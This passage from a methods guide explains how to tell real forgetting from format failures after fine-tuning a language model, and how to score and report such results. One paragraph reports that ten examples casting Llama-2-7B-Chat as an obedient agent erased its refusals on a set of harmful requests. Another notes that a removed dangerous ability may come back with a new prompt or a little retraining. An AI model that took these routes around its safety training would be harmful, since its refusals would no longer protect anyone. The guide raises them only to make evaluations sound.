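Alternatively, the SFT models may have given readable answers and got nearly all of them wrong. To be wrong 97.7% of the time on a balanced yes/no test, a model would have to tell fakes from genuine answers almost perfectly and then give the opposite verdict. That would be strange, but it would show that the model still had the ability. A score of 2.3% is therefore no evidence that SFT destroyed the ability to spot made-up content, but it doesn't show that the ability survived either, because more than 95% of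 the questions probably got no usable answer.

The base model also scored below guessing, so RL's gain of 5 points could come from more readable answers rather than better judgement.

Other scores from Huan and colleagues make a format problem even more likely. They tested Alibaba's own tuned Qwen3-14B in both of its modes, which use the same parameters and differ only in the prompt. Its score fell from 70.7% in ordinary mode to 5.5% in thinking mode on HaluEval, from 44.1% to 2.6% on CoQA, and from 90.5% to 42.9% on IFEval. The thinking SFT model scored 1.7% on CoQA and 42.3% on IFEval. On all three tests, it did about as well as Qwen3-14B in thinking mode, which had not lost any ability.

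This doesn't fully explain why the thinking SFT model scored only 38.2% on MC-TACO, when Qwen3-14B in thinking mode scored 66.1%. The ordinary SFT model also needs a different explanation, since it was trained on solutions without long reasoning.

Li and colleagues found similarly low scores when they introduced the test. Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, scored 6.68% on the question-answering task. They suggest that models do badly because the fakes look so much like the genuine answers, which could explain a score near 50% but not one near 7%.

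The score from guessing also depends on the mix of correct answers. For another part of HaluEval, human readers marked 977 of 5,000 ChatGPT responses as containing made-up content. Always answering "yes" would score 19.5%, and always answering "no" would score 80.5%. Vicuna, another early open model, scored 19.48%, and two older OpenAI models scored 80.42% and 80.40%. These models may have given nearly the same answer to every item. If so, the 61-point gap has little to do with skill. An evaluator should calculate the score for each constant answer before interpreting a model's result.

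### Checks to run before calling an ability lost

The team should start by reading failed outputs, which is the easiest check. It can take fifty, along with the parent model's outputs for the same prompts, and sort them all into wrong answers, correct answers in the wrong form, outputs with no answer, and outputs that the length limit cut off. Ideally, the person sorting doesn't know which model wrote which output. If most failures are clearly wrong answers in the requested form, formatting isn't the main problem. If most contain no answer, the team still doesn't know whether the model could have given one.

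Next, the team should count unreadable answers separately. Suppose a law test has 1,000 yes/no questions, split evenly between the two answers. The parent model gives 980 readable answers, of which 780 are correct. The tuned model gives 120, of which 90 are correct. Overall accuracy falls from 78% to 9%, but accuracy on readable answers falls only from about 80% to 75%.

The tuned model may have lost more than 5 points of legal knowledge, because it may have given readable answers mainly to easy questions. To check this, the team should look at the parent's accuracy on the same 120 questions. That comparison doesn't cover the other 880. The tuned model's true score would be 97% if it could have answered all of those correctly and 9% if it could have answered none. Where a person can find the answer in an output, the team should correct the scoring program and rescore the saved outputs of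 both models.

The third check is to **score the likelihood of each option**. The evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" after the question, so every question gets a usable answer. This often takes little extra work. *Concepts & Architecture*, part of the documentation for the widely used testing program lm-evaluation-harness, describes how to run the same items as multiple choice or with free-text answers.

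If the tuned model matches its parent on this score, it can still distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its written answers failed for some other reason. A score near 50% is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost the knowledge or may need to write out its reasoning before it can answer. If the model was about to start its response with "Okay", it gives both options a tiny probability, and the difference between them may mean little. In that case the evaluator can let the model finish its reasoning, add "The answer is", and compare the options there.

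The team should use the same method for both models and avoid comparing drops in score across tasks scored in different ways. Sun and Dredze scored classification by the label whose first token had the highest score, but had models write up to 60 tokens for writing tasks. A copy tuned on writing therefore couldn't lose classification points by answering in prose, while a copy tuned on classification could lose writing points by answering with a label. This is another reason not to conclude from their results that training on classification does more damage.

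The fourth check is to **vary the prompt and add solved examples**. Sun and Dredze tested their tuned copies of OLMo-1B with the prompt format used in tuning, with bare inputs and outputs, and with written instructions. The performance of copies tuned from early pretraining checkpoints depended heavily on matching the tuning format. Copies tuned from later checkpoints performed better with the other formats. They tested only one small model, but the result suggests that testing with a single prompt may particularly underestimate a tuned model that had little pretraining.

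Solved examples can teach the task as well as the format, so the team should take them from another subject. For a test on law, yes/no questions about geography show the model how to answer without teaching it any law. If the score then rises a lot, the model had the ability and needed help with the format. If the score doesn't rise, the model may still have the ability, since solved examples did not reveal what OLMo-1B had learned about MNLI in pretraining.

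The team could also give the model the first few tokens of the answer. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that the link between a model's knowledge and a task often depends on only those tokens. If so, supplying them should recover much of the score.

If none of this works, the team can briefly retrain a copy on unrelated items, such as twenty yes/no questions about geography, and repeat the law test. Twenty geography questions can't teach law, so if the score recovers, the model still had the knowledge. If the score stays low, either the model has lost the knowledge or the retraining was too short or too different from the test to restore the score. The team also needs to retrain the parent model in the same way, since its score might rise too.

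### Spurious forgetting

The best evidence for this last check comes from Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They call a drop in performance "spurious forgetting" when the underlying knowledge remains. They describe performance as the sum of knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a task. The sum is only a loose description, since a model with all the knowledge but no ability to apply it would score zero.

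They trained a model from scratch so that they could control what it knew, using invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthday and a university. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people (Task 0), and after that on questions about 20,000 new people (Task 1). Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within the first 150 of Task 1's 62,500 training steps.

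They then took copies of the model at different points, retrained each on half of the Task 0 questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. The copy taken after 150 steps of Task 1 got almost 100% on that other half, and the copy taken at the end of Task 1 got 96%. One invented person's birthday can't be worked out from another's, so the model must have kept nearly all of those facts throughout.

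Changes in the model's parameters may explain the sudden fall. At the start of Task 1, the changes that improved performance on the new people made it worse on the old ones. These early changes also lay in nearly the same directions as those from Task 0 training. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the first 150 steps mostly undid what the model had learned about applying its knowledge. Keeping the lower layers fixed during Task 1 raised final Task 0 accuracy from 11% to 44%, still far below what retraining recovered.

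Both tasks used the same kind of question, so the model probably gave a readable but wrong birthday or university. Counting unreadable answers wouldn't have revealed the problem. A model can therefore retain both the knowledge and the answer format but be unable to access the knowledge.

However, retraining on half of Task 0 helps a model far more than a few unrelated items would. Zheng and colleagues' results on real models are closer to the proposed check but harder to interpret. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight different tasks in turn, accuracy on a task sometimes dropped to zero and then rebounded during later training. This suggests that training on other tasks can restore access to an ability, though some of those tasks may have taught overlapping skills.

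They also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient agent. Its safety score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the score back to about 99%, but those examples taught the behaviour that the test measures. The biographies are better evidence that knowledge survived, because the retraining there couldn't have supplied the missing facts.

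### When learning a style causes wrong answers

A careful evaluator can test format and ability separately, but learning a new format may also damage ability. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) proves that in a simple classifier, learning a preferred way to express correct answers can itself cause wrong answers.

Their classifier chooses between two answers, each of which can be written in M equivalent ways, such as "4" and "four". Each expression's score is the sum of an answer score, which all expressions of that answer share, and a style score. The style scores for each answer add up to zero, and the classifier outputs the expression with the highest total. Here is an invented example in which the correct answer is yes.

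| Expression | Answer score | Style score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| "correct" | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| "no" | 0.6 | +0.5 | 1.1 |
| "incorrect" | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The answer scores favour yes, but the classifier outputs "no" because training has given that word such a strong advantage over "incorrect".

SFT can create this advantage even if the teacher is always right. Starting from a classifier with no style preference, the first step of SFT on a new task changes the style weights of an expression, in directions that have nothing to do with the correct answer, by an average of

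(η / 2) (ρ − 1/M) μ.

Here η is the step size, ρ is how often the teacher uses the expression when its answer is correct, and μ is the average prompt in the new task. The change is zero if the teacher uses all expressions equally. RL rewards every correct expression equally, so it never creates a preference in this model.

Liang and colleagues then start both methods from a classifier that makes no mistakes on an earlier task. If μ isn't zero and the teacher's style preference is stronger for one answer than the other, SFT causes errors on both the old and new tasks, at least up to a certain amount of training, while RL causes none.

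The proof covers a linear classifier with fixed inputs and idealised updates, and it assumes a starting point with no style preferences, which no pretrained language model has. It shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't establish how much forgetting it causes in practice. Liang and colleagues also cite an experiment on handwritten digits in which two SFT runs used different mixtures of equally correct labels and retained different amounts of earlier skill. This result fits the theory, but the experiment didn't involve language models either.

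Evaluators who score by likelihood should therefore include several wordings of each option. When the totals in the table are converted to probabilities, "yes" and "correct" have a combined 57%, so adding up the wordings recovers the right answer, which comparing only "yes" with "no" would miss.

### Two claims and the scores they need

If a user asks for an email and gets 3,000 tokens of repetitive planning, the ability to write emails is lost to that user, even if likelihood scores suggest the model still has it. This is a good reason to take format failures seriously, but it doesn't show that the model itself has lost the ability. Evaluators tend to conflate these two claims.

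The first claim is that **the tuned model does the task worse in use**. Testing it requires scoring written answers under the prompts and length limits that users will have. Outputs with no answer count as failures. A right answer that a user could easily read counts as correct even if the scoring program missed it. The evaluator shouldn't use likelihoods or retraining here, since users won't.

The second claim is that **fine-tuning removed the ability**. To support it, the team needs the best score it can get from each model with the same reasonable effort, including solved examples, scoring answers by likelihood, and brief retraining. It should choose the best prompt for each model using questions that aren't in the final test, to avoid picking a prompt that scored well by luck. It should also describe its effort, because failing to recover the ability with twenty examples doesn't show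 that it is gone.

The law test might give these results:

| Score | Parent | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct written answers, users' prompt | 78% | 9% |
| Likelihood of "yes" and "no" | 79% | 71% |
| Written answers after retraining on 20 geography questions | 80% | 77% |

The tuned model is 69 points worse in use, but only 3 points worse after the same retraining. The team shouldn't release it for legal questions as it stands, but they don't need to teach it law again. A better prompt or a few varied examples in the fine-tuning data may be enough.

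The second kind of score matters even more when a team wants to remove an ability. If fine-tuning was meant to stop a model from giving instructions for making a weapon, a score of 0% under the usual prompt is weak evidence of success, because someone could restore the ability with a different prompt or a few training examples.

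## Measuring the change and its uncertainty

After the same brief retraining, the tuned model in the law example scored 77% and its parent scored 80%. The team can't tell from these two percentages alone whether the 3-point gap is a real loss or due to chance.

Suppose the team runs a different law test with 1,000 four-option questions. The parent answers 700 correctly and the tuned model 680. The tuned model misses 80 questions that the parent got right and correctly answers 60 that the parent got wrong.

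### Three measures of change

If p is the parent's accuracy, t the tuned model's and c the chance level, then

absolute change = t − p,

relative change = (t − p) / p,

chance-corrected change = (t − c) / (1 − c) − (p − c) / (1 − c).

On the law test, the absolute change is −2.0 points and the relative change is −2.9%. The chance-corrected score falls 2.7 points, from 60.0% to 57.3%. This score estimates the share of answers a model knows, assuming it guesses evenly among the options when it doesn't know. That assumption is rough, since a model that can rule out two options will guess right half the time.

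The three measures can disagree badly. Here are three invented results from one fine-tuning run.

| Test | Parent | Tuned model | Absolute | Relative | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 80% | 72% | −8 points | −10% | −16 points |
| Hard questions, written answers | 30% | 20% | −10 points | −33% | −10 points |
| Easy questions, written answers | 90% | 78% | −12 points | −13% | −12 points |

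The worst result is the third test by absolute change, the second by relative change and the first by chance-corrected change.

Absolute change is the right measure for estimating how many more wrong answers to expect. Chance-corrected change is better for comparing or averaging tests with different numbers of options. Relative change is the riskiest because a low parent score inflates it, as happened with CoQA in Huan and colleagues' index.

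Chance correction can't fix a format problem. It turns a score of 2.3% on a balanced yes/no test into −95%, which makes no sense as the share of answers the model knows.

### How much could be luck

A standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from testing on these 1,000 questions instead of another 1,000 of the same kind. If the two models had answered separate sets of N questions, the standard error of the difference would be

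√( p(1 − p)/N + t(1 − t)/N ) = 2.1 points.

But both models answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. A *paired* comparison takes this into account. With L answers lost and G gained, its standard error is

√( (L + G)/N − ((G − L)/N)² ) / √N = 1.2 points.

The 95% interval is the change plus or minus about two standard errors, which here runs from −4.3 to +0.3 points. This range includes zero, so a report of "no significant loss" would be true, but it would omit that the result is also consistent with a 4-point loss. With 4,000 questions and the same rate of lost and gained answers, the standard error would be 0.6 points, and a 2-point drop would be fairly clear.

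The team should compare two models tuned from the same parent directly with each other, in a paired comparison, because the parent's score cancels out when one model's change is subtracted from the other's.

This standard error does not include variation between training runs. Training again with the examples in a different random order would produce a slightly different model, so a claim about a tuning method, rather than one checkpoint, needs several runs. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but ten questions about the same court case are not. Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the probability that at least one of 16 independent tests would have a 95% interval that excludes zero is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

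### Counting forgotten answers

The tuned model may not have forgotten all 80 of the answers it lost, because guessing alone can produce similar losses. Suppose the parent reliably answers 600 questions correctly and guesses on the other 400. It gets about 100 of those right by luck, for a total of about 700. If the same model guessed again, it would lose about 75 of its 100 lucky answers and gain about 75 of the 300 it had missed. These changes would look like forgetting and learning, even though the model's ability had not changed.

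So the 80 lost answers by themselves are weak evidence of forgetting. The net change of −20 is more informative, because fresh guessing should add about as many correct answers as it removes. The figure of 75 is close to a worst case, since a tuned model that has barely changed may repeat most of its parent's guesses. The team can get a more realistic figure by running the parent a second time with the answer options reordered and counting how many answers change.

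Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, still prefer to count losses and gains separately, because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They compared models before and after a stage of training in almost 30 cases, using 12 public benchmarks. To correct for luck on questions with k options, they subtract

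(1 − p) / (k − 1) × (1 − t)

from the share of lost answers, and the same amount from the share gained. The first factor estimates how many answers the parent guessed correctly, and the second is the tuned model's overall error rate. On the law test this removes 32 questions from each count and leaves 48 forgotten and 28 gained.

That correction is too small if the model still doesn't know the answers it guessed. The formula assumes that the tuned model gets those questions wrong 32% of the time, like any others, when a model that is still guessing would get 75% of them wrong. For the parent that merely guesses afresh, the formula removes 30 of the 75 lost answers and reports the other 45 as forgotten. (The example that Harmon and colleagues print, a fall from 80% to 70%, also doesn't match their formula. They give about 6% forgotten, but the formula gives 8%.)

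The table shows some of their corrected results, as percentages of all questions.

| Model after training | Parent knew | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, further pretraining on code | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, instruction tuning | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| s1.1-32B, small set of reasoning examples | 74.3 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| OpenMath2-8B, large set of mathematics examples | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |
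| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B, large set of code examples | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| INTELLECT-2-32B, large RL run | 79.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Harmon and colleagues use Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whose losses and gains nearly cancel out, to show that averages hide forgetting. But its parent knew about the same share of the answers as the parent in the law example, so with four options, fresh guessing alone would leave about 4.5% in each of the lost and gained columns after the correction. More than half of the apparent forgetting could therefore be guesswork. Harmon and colleagues also sampled answers with some randomness, which makes answers more likely to change by chance. INTELLECT-2, which they believe hardly differs from its parent, still shows 1.3% lost and 1.4% gained.

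The losses of 18% and 29% are too large to attribute to guessing, but they may not reflect lost knowledge. When the researchers read outputs from the code models, they found answers inside Python code, and numbers where the test required a letter. They acknowledge that their measure can count a failure to elicit an ability as forgetting.

Their main finding is that widely used tuning methods mostly cause low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier experiments that trained models on one task after another had suggested. Larger models generally forgot less. The greatest losses were often in the "culture" category, but it contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations.

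*Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) measures forgetting by the rise in log perplexity, the average negative log-probability per token, on each example from the model's earlier training data. This graded measure avoids lucky guesses and captures partial losses that a right-or-wrong score would miss. However, log perplexity can also rise when only the model's style has changed.

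### Comparing two tuning methods

Suppose method A raises the grade-school model to 90% on held-out word problems and lowers its battery score by 8 points, while method B raises it to 80% and lowers the battery score by 3. Method B may do less damage for the same amount of learning, or the model may just have learned less. If A had lowered the battery score by only 2 points when the model passed 80%, A would be the better method at that level. A fair comparison therefore uses checkpoints with equal ID scores.

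A comparison of fine-tuning methods should also test each method at several learning rates, because results at a single rate may reflect that setting more than the methods. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, cutting the learning rate to a tenth prevented most of the damage that ordinary SFT caused.

The team needs to set a rule for choosing checkpoints before it sees any OOD scores. For example, it could take the first checkpoint within one point of the run's best score on a validation set of word problems, then report results on other problems. Without such a rule, the team may be able to support either conclusion by choosing a different checkpoint. Lin and colleagues saw accuracy on changed instructions rise briefly during SFT and then collapse, and Jin and colleagues found a similar early peak.

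Measuring forgetting also requires a rule for choosing the reference score. Liang and colleagues use a formula common in research on learning tasks in sequence, which subtracts a model's final accuracy on a task from its best accuracy at any earlier checkpoint. This tends to overstate forgetting because the best of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. For a single fine-tuning run, the parent model's score is a better reference.

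*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2022) tested on 14 datasets whether models that needed fewer training examples did better OOD than other models with the same ID performance. It concluded that good OOD performance often still requires task-specific decisions.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT and RL over many settings. They tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval, WinoGrande and HumanEval. The SFT solutions came from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. RL rewarded correct answers and included no penalty for moving away from the parent model.

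The researchers plotted each run's new-task score against its score on the old abilities. The best runs form a *Pareto frontier*, meaning no other run beats them on one score without doing worse on the other. They kept runs within 2 points of the frontier and fitted an exponential curve through them. RL's curve stayed nearly flat as the new-task score rose, while SFT's fell. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop in the old-abilities score.

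Keeping only the runs near the frontier favours those that scored well by chance, and a method with more runs is likely to have more of them. This probably doesn't explain RL's lead, because the listed settings allow 80 combinations for SFT and only 10 for RL. A more serious limit is that the lowest SFT learning rate was 0.00001, so the curve doesn't show how SFT would have performed at lower rates.

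Next they looked for something that would predict forgetting regardless of the method, and settled on the KL divergence between parent and tuned model. For a prompt x it is

KL = Σ p_parent(y | x) log [ p_parent(y | x) / p_tuned(y | x) ],

where the sum covers all possible answers y. If the parent splits its probability equally between two answers and the tuned model splits it 60/40, the divergence is 0.02. At 90/10 it is 0.51. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged it over prompts from the new task, so the measurement needs no data from the old ones.

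The most detailed test of the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting used a small image network trained on pictures of clothing and digits. For the digits, any label with the right parity counted as correct, so "0" and "4" were both correct for an 8. The network was then fine-tuned only on digits and tested on clothing. A curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL explained 71%.

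Two other experiments suggest that the training answers matter more than the algorithm. In the image network, SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the parent caused even less forgetting than RL. On the chemistry questions, training the model to imitate its own correct answers did about as well as full RL. Adding another model's wrong answers to the SFT data, as examples to avoid, didn't help much.

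This happens because RL reweights what the model already writes. If a parent gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.5, keeping only the correct ones and rescaling gives 0.8 and 0.2. SFT on a teacher that always writes the second answer would instead push these probabilities towards 0 and 1. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RL converges on the always-correct solution closest to the parent. However, the proof measures KL in the opposite direction from the formula above, and they acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet its conditions.

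### Later challenges to the KL result

Later work mostly supports the idea that training on a model's own answers causes less forgetting, but it gives weaker support for KL as a predictor of forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that RL caused less forgetting than SFT, and that SFT on answers from an RL run reduced forgetting. However, the correlation between KL and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model kept more of its old ability than the SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. The two methods did similar damage when the model had adapted only a little to the new task.

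*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT causes much less forgetting than people think, and attributes much of it to training settings. In its Llama-3.1-8B tests, higher learning rates could improve performance on the new task but caused substantial losses elsewhere. In Qwen2.5 models, losses in different abilities were highly correlated across settings. More than one test of forgetting is still needed, because destructive settings lower most scores together and so raise the correlation in any sweep that includes them.

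The choice of teacher may matter too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models on solutions from Qwen3-32B and saw much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as the teacher. The Qwen SFT model also beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond. The mismatch with the teacher is a reasonable explanation for Gemma's broader forgetting, but Gemma had also already been instruction-tuned, so it had more to forget.

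The evidence that RL often forgets less is stronger than the evidence for a general law relating KL to forgetting. KL takes little compute to measure, so a team can use it as a warning during training. But *GFT* (2026) overstates its value by presenting average KL as a more direct measure of forgetting than benchmark scores, since benchmarks test old abilities and KL on new-task prompts only predicts how they will change.

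### Effective robustness

A tuned model's OOD score often rises simply because the model has become better at the task. *Effective robustness* is the part of the OOD score above what the ID score predicts. The idea comes from image classification, where Taori and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 models trained on ImageNet. Models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, in a pattern regular enough to fit a line. As Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, define it,

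effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy),

where β is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts. The researchers fit the line after converting each accuracy a to log(a / (1 − a)), which makes the relation straighter.

Suppose the line predicts 66.5% OOD accuracy for a model with 80% ID accuracy, and 81.7% for one with 90%. Fine-tuning raises a model's ID accuracy from 80% to 90% and its OOD accuracy from 70% to 82%. Its effective robustness falls from 3.5 points to 0.3, although its OOD accuracy rises by 12 points.

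Andreassen and colleagues found this pattern in pretrained image models. Effective robustness generally rose early in fine-tuning, peaked, and then faded, while ID and OOD accuracy both kept improving. Networks trained from scratch never showed much of it. It was greater after pretraining on larger and more varied data, and on some test sets a little remained at the end of fine-tuning. None of the methods they tried for preserving it kept it high once ID accuracy was high. In GeneralPoints, by contrast, OOD accuracy itself fell.

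For language models, the fitted line is often hard to trust. Fitting it requires many comparison models that cover the relevant range of ID scores, and ten checkpoints from one run are a poor substitute because they are all versions of the same model. The line also applies only to the pair of tests used to fit it. *GLUE-X* (2022) evaluated 21 language models on eight classification tasks and usually found a linear relation between ID and OOD scores, but its coefficient depended mainly on the choice of OOD dataset.

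Some pairs of tests have become too easy to be useful. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) compared 19 fine-tuned models and found several pairs on which a model could score above 90% ID with almost no drop OOD. Other pairs were still hard. Among models tuned on SNLI and tested on inferences about named entities, the smallest drop was from 91.4% ID to 66.7% OOD. Low scores on multiple-choice tests level off at chance, which bends the line.

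Language models don't share a training set, as most of the ImageNet models did, so "in-distribution" doesn't mean the same thing for all of them. A model that saw the OOD test during pretraining will score above the line without being more robust. For unrelated tasks, there may be no reason to expect the line to hold during fine-tuning, as the iGSM results showed. If the team has no good line, it should compare checkpoints with equal ID scores.

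### What to report

Even a careful comparison is hard to check if the report gives only percentages. With 1,000 questions, scores of 70% and 68% could mean 20 answers lost and none gained, or 320 lost and 300 gained. The standard error would be 0.4 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second. A reader needs at least the following:

- the exact parent model, and the base model if the report makes claims about pretraining;
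- the coverage sheet for the fine-tuning data, and the rows that each OOD test changes;
- every learning rate, batch size and training length that the team tried, with the number of runs at each;
- the checkpoint rule, the data it used, and when the team fixed it;
- the prompts, solved examples, sampling settings, length limits and scoring program for each model;
- for each test, the number of questions, the chance level, both scores, the unreadable answers, and the answers lost and gained;
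- the paired standard error, and whether it reflects one training run or several;
- results for the whole battery, including tests that didn't change and any that the team added later.

If possible, the team should also publish both models' answers to every question, so that others can rescore them. For the law test, the entry might read: "The test has 1,000 four-option questions. The parent model scored 70.0% and the tuned model scored 68.0%, a change of −2.0 points (95% interval −4.3 to +0.3). The tuned model got 80 questions wrong that the parent got right, and 60 right that the parent got wrong. All answers were readable. We did one training run and chose the checkpoint on held-out word problems before scoring this test."
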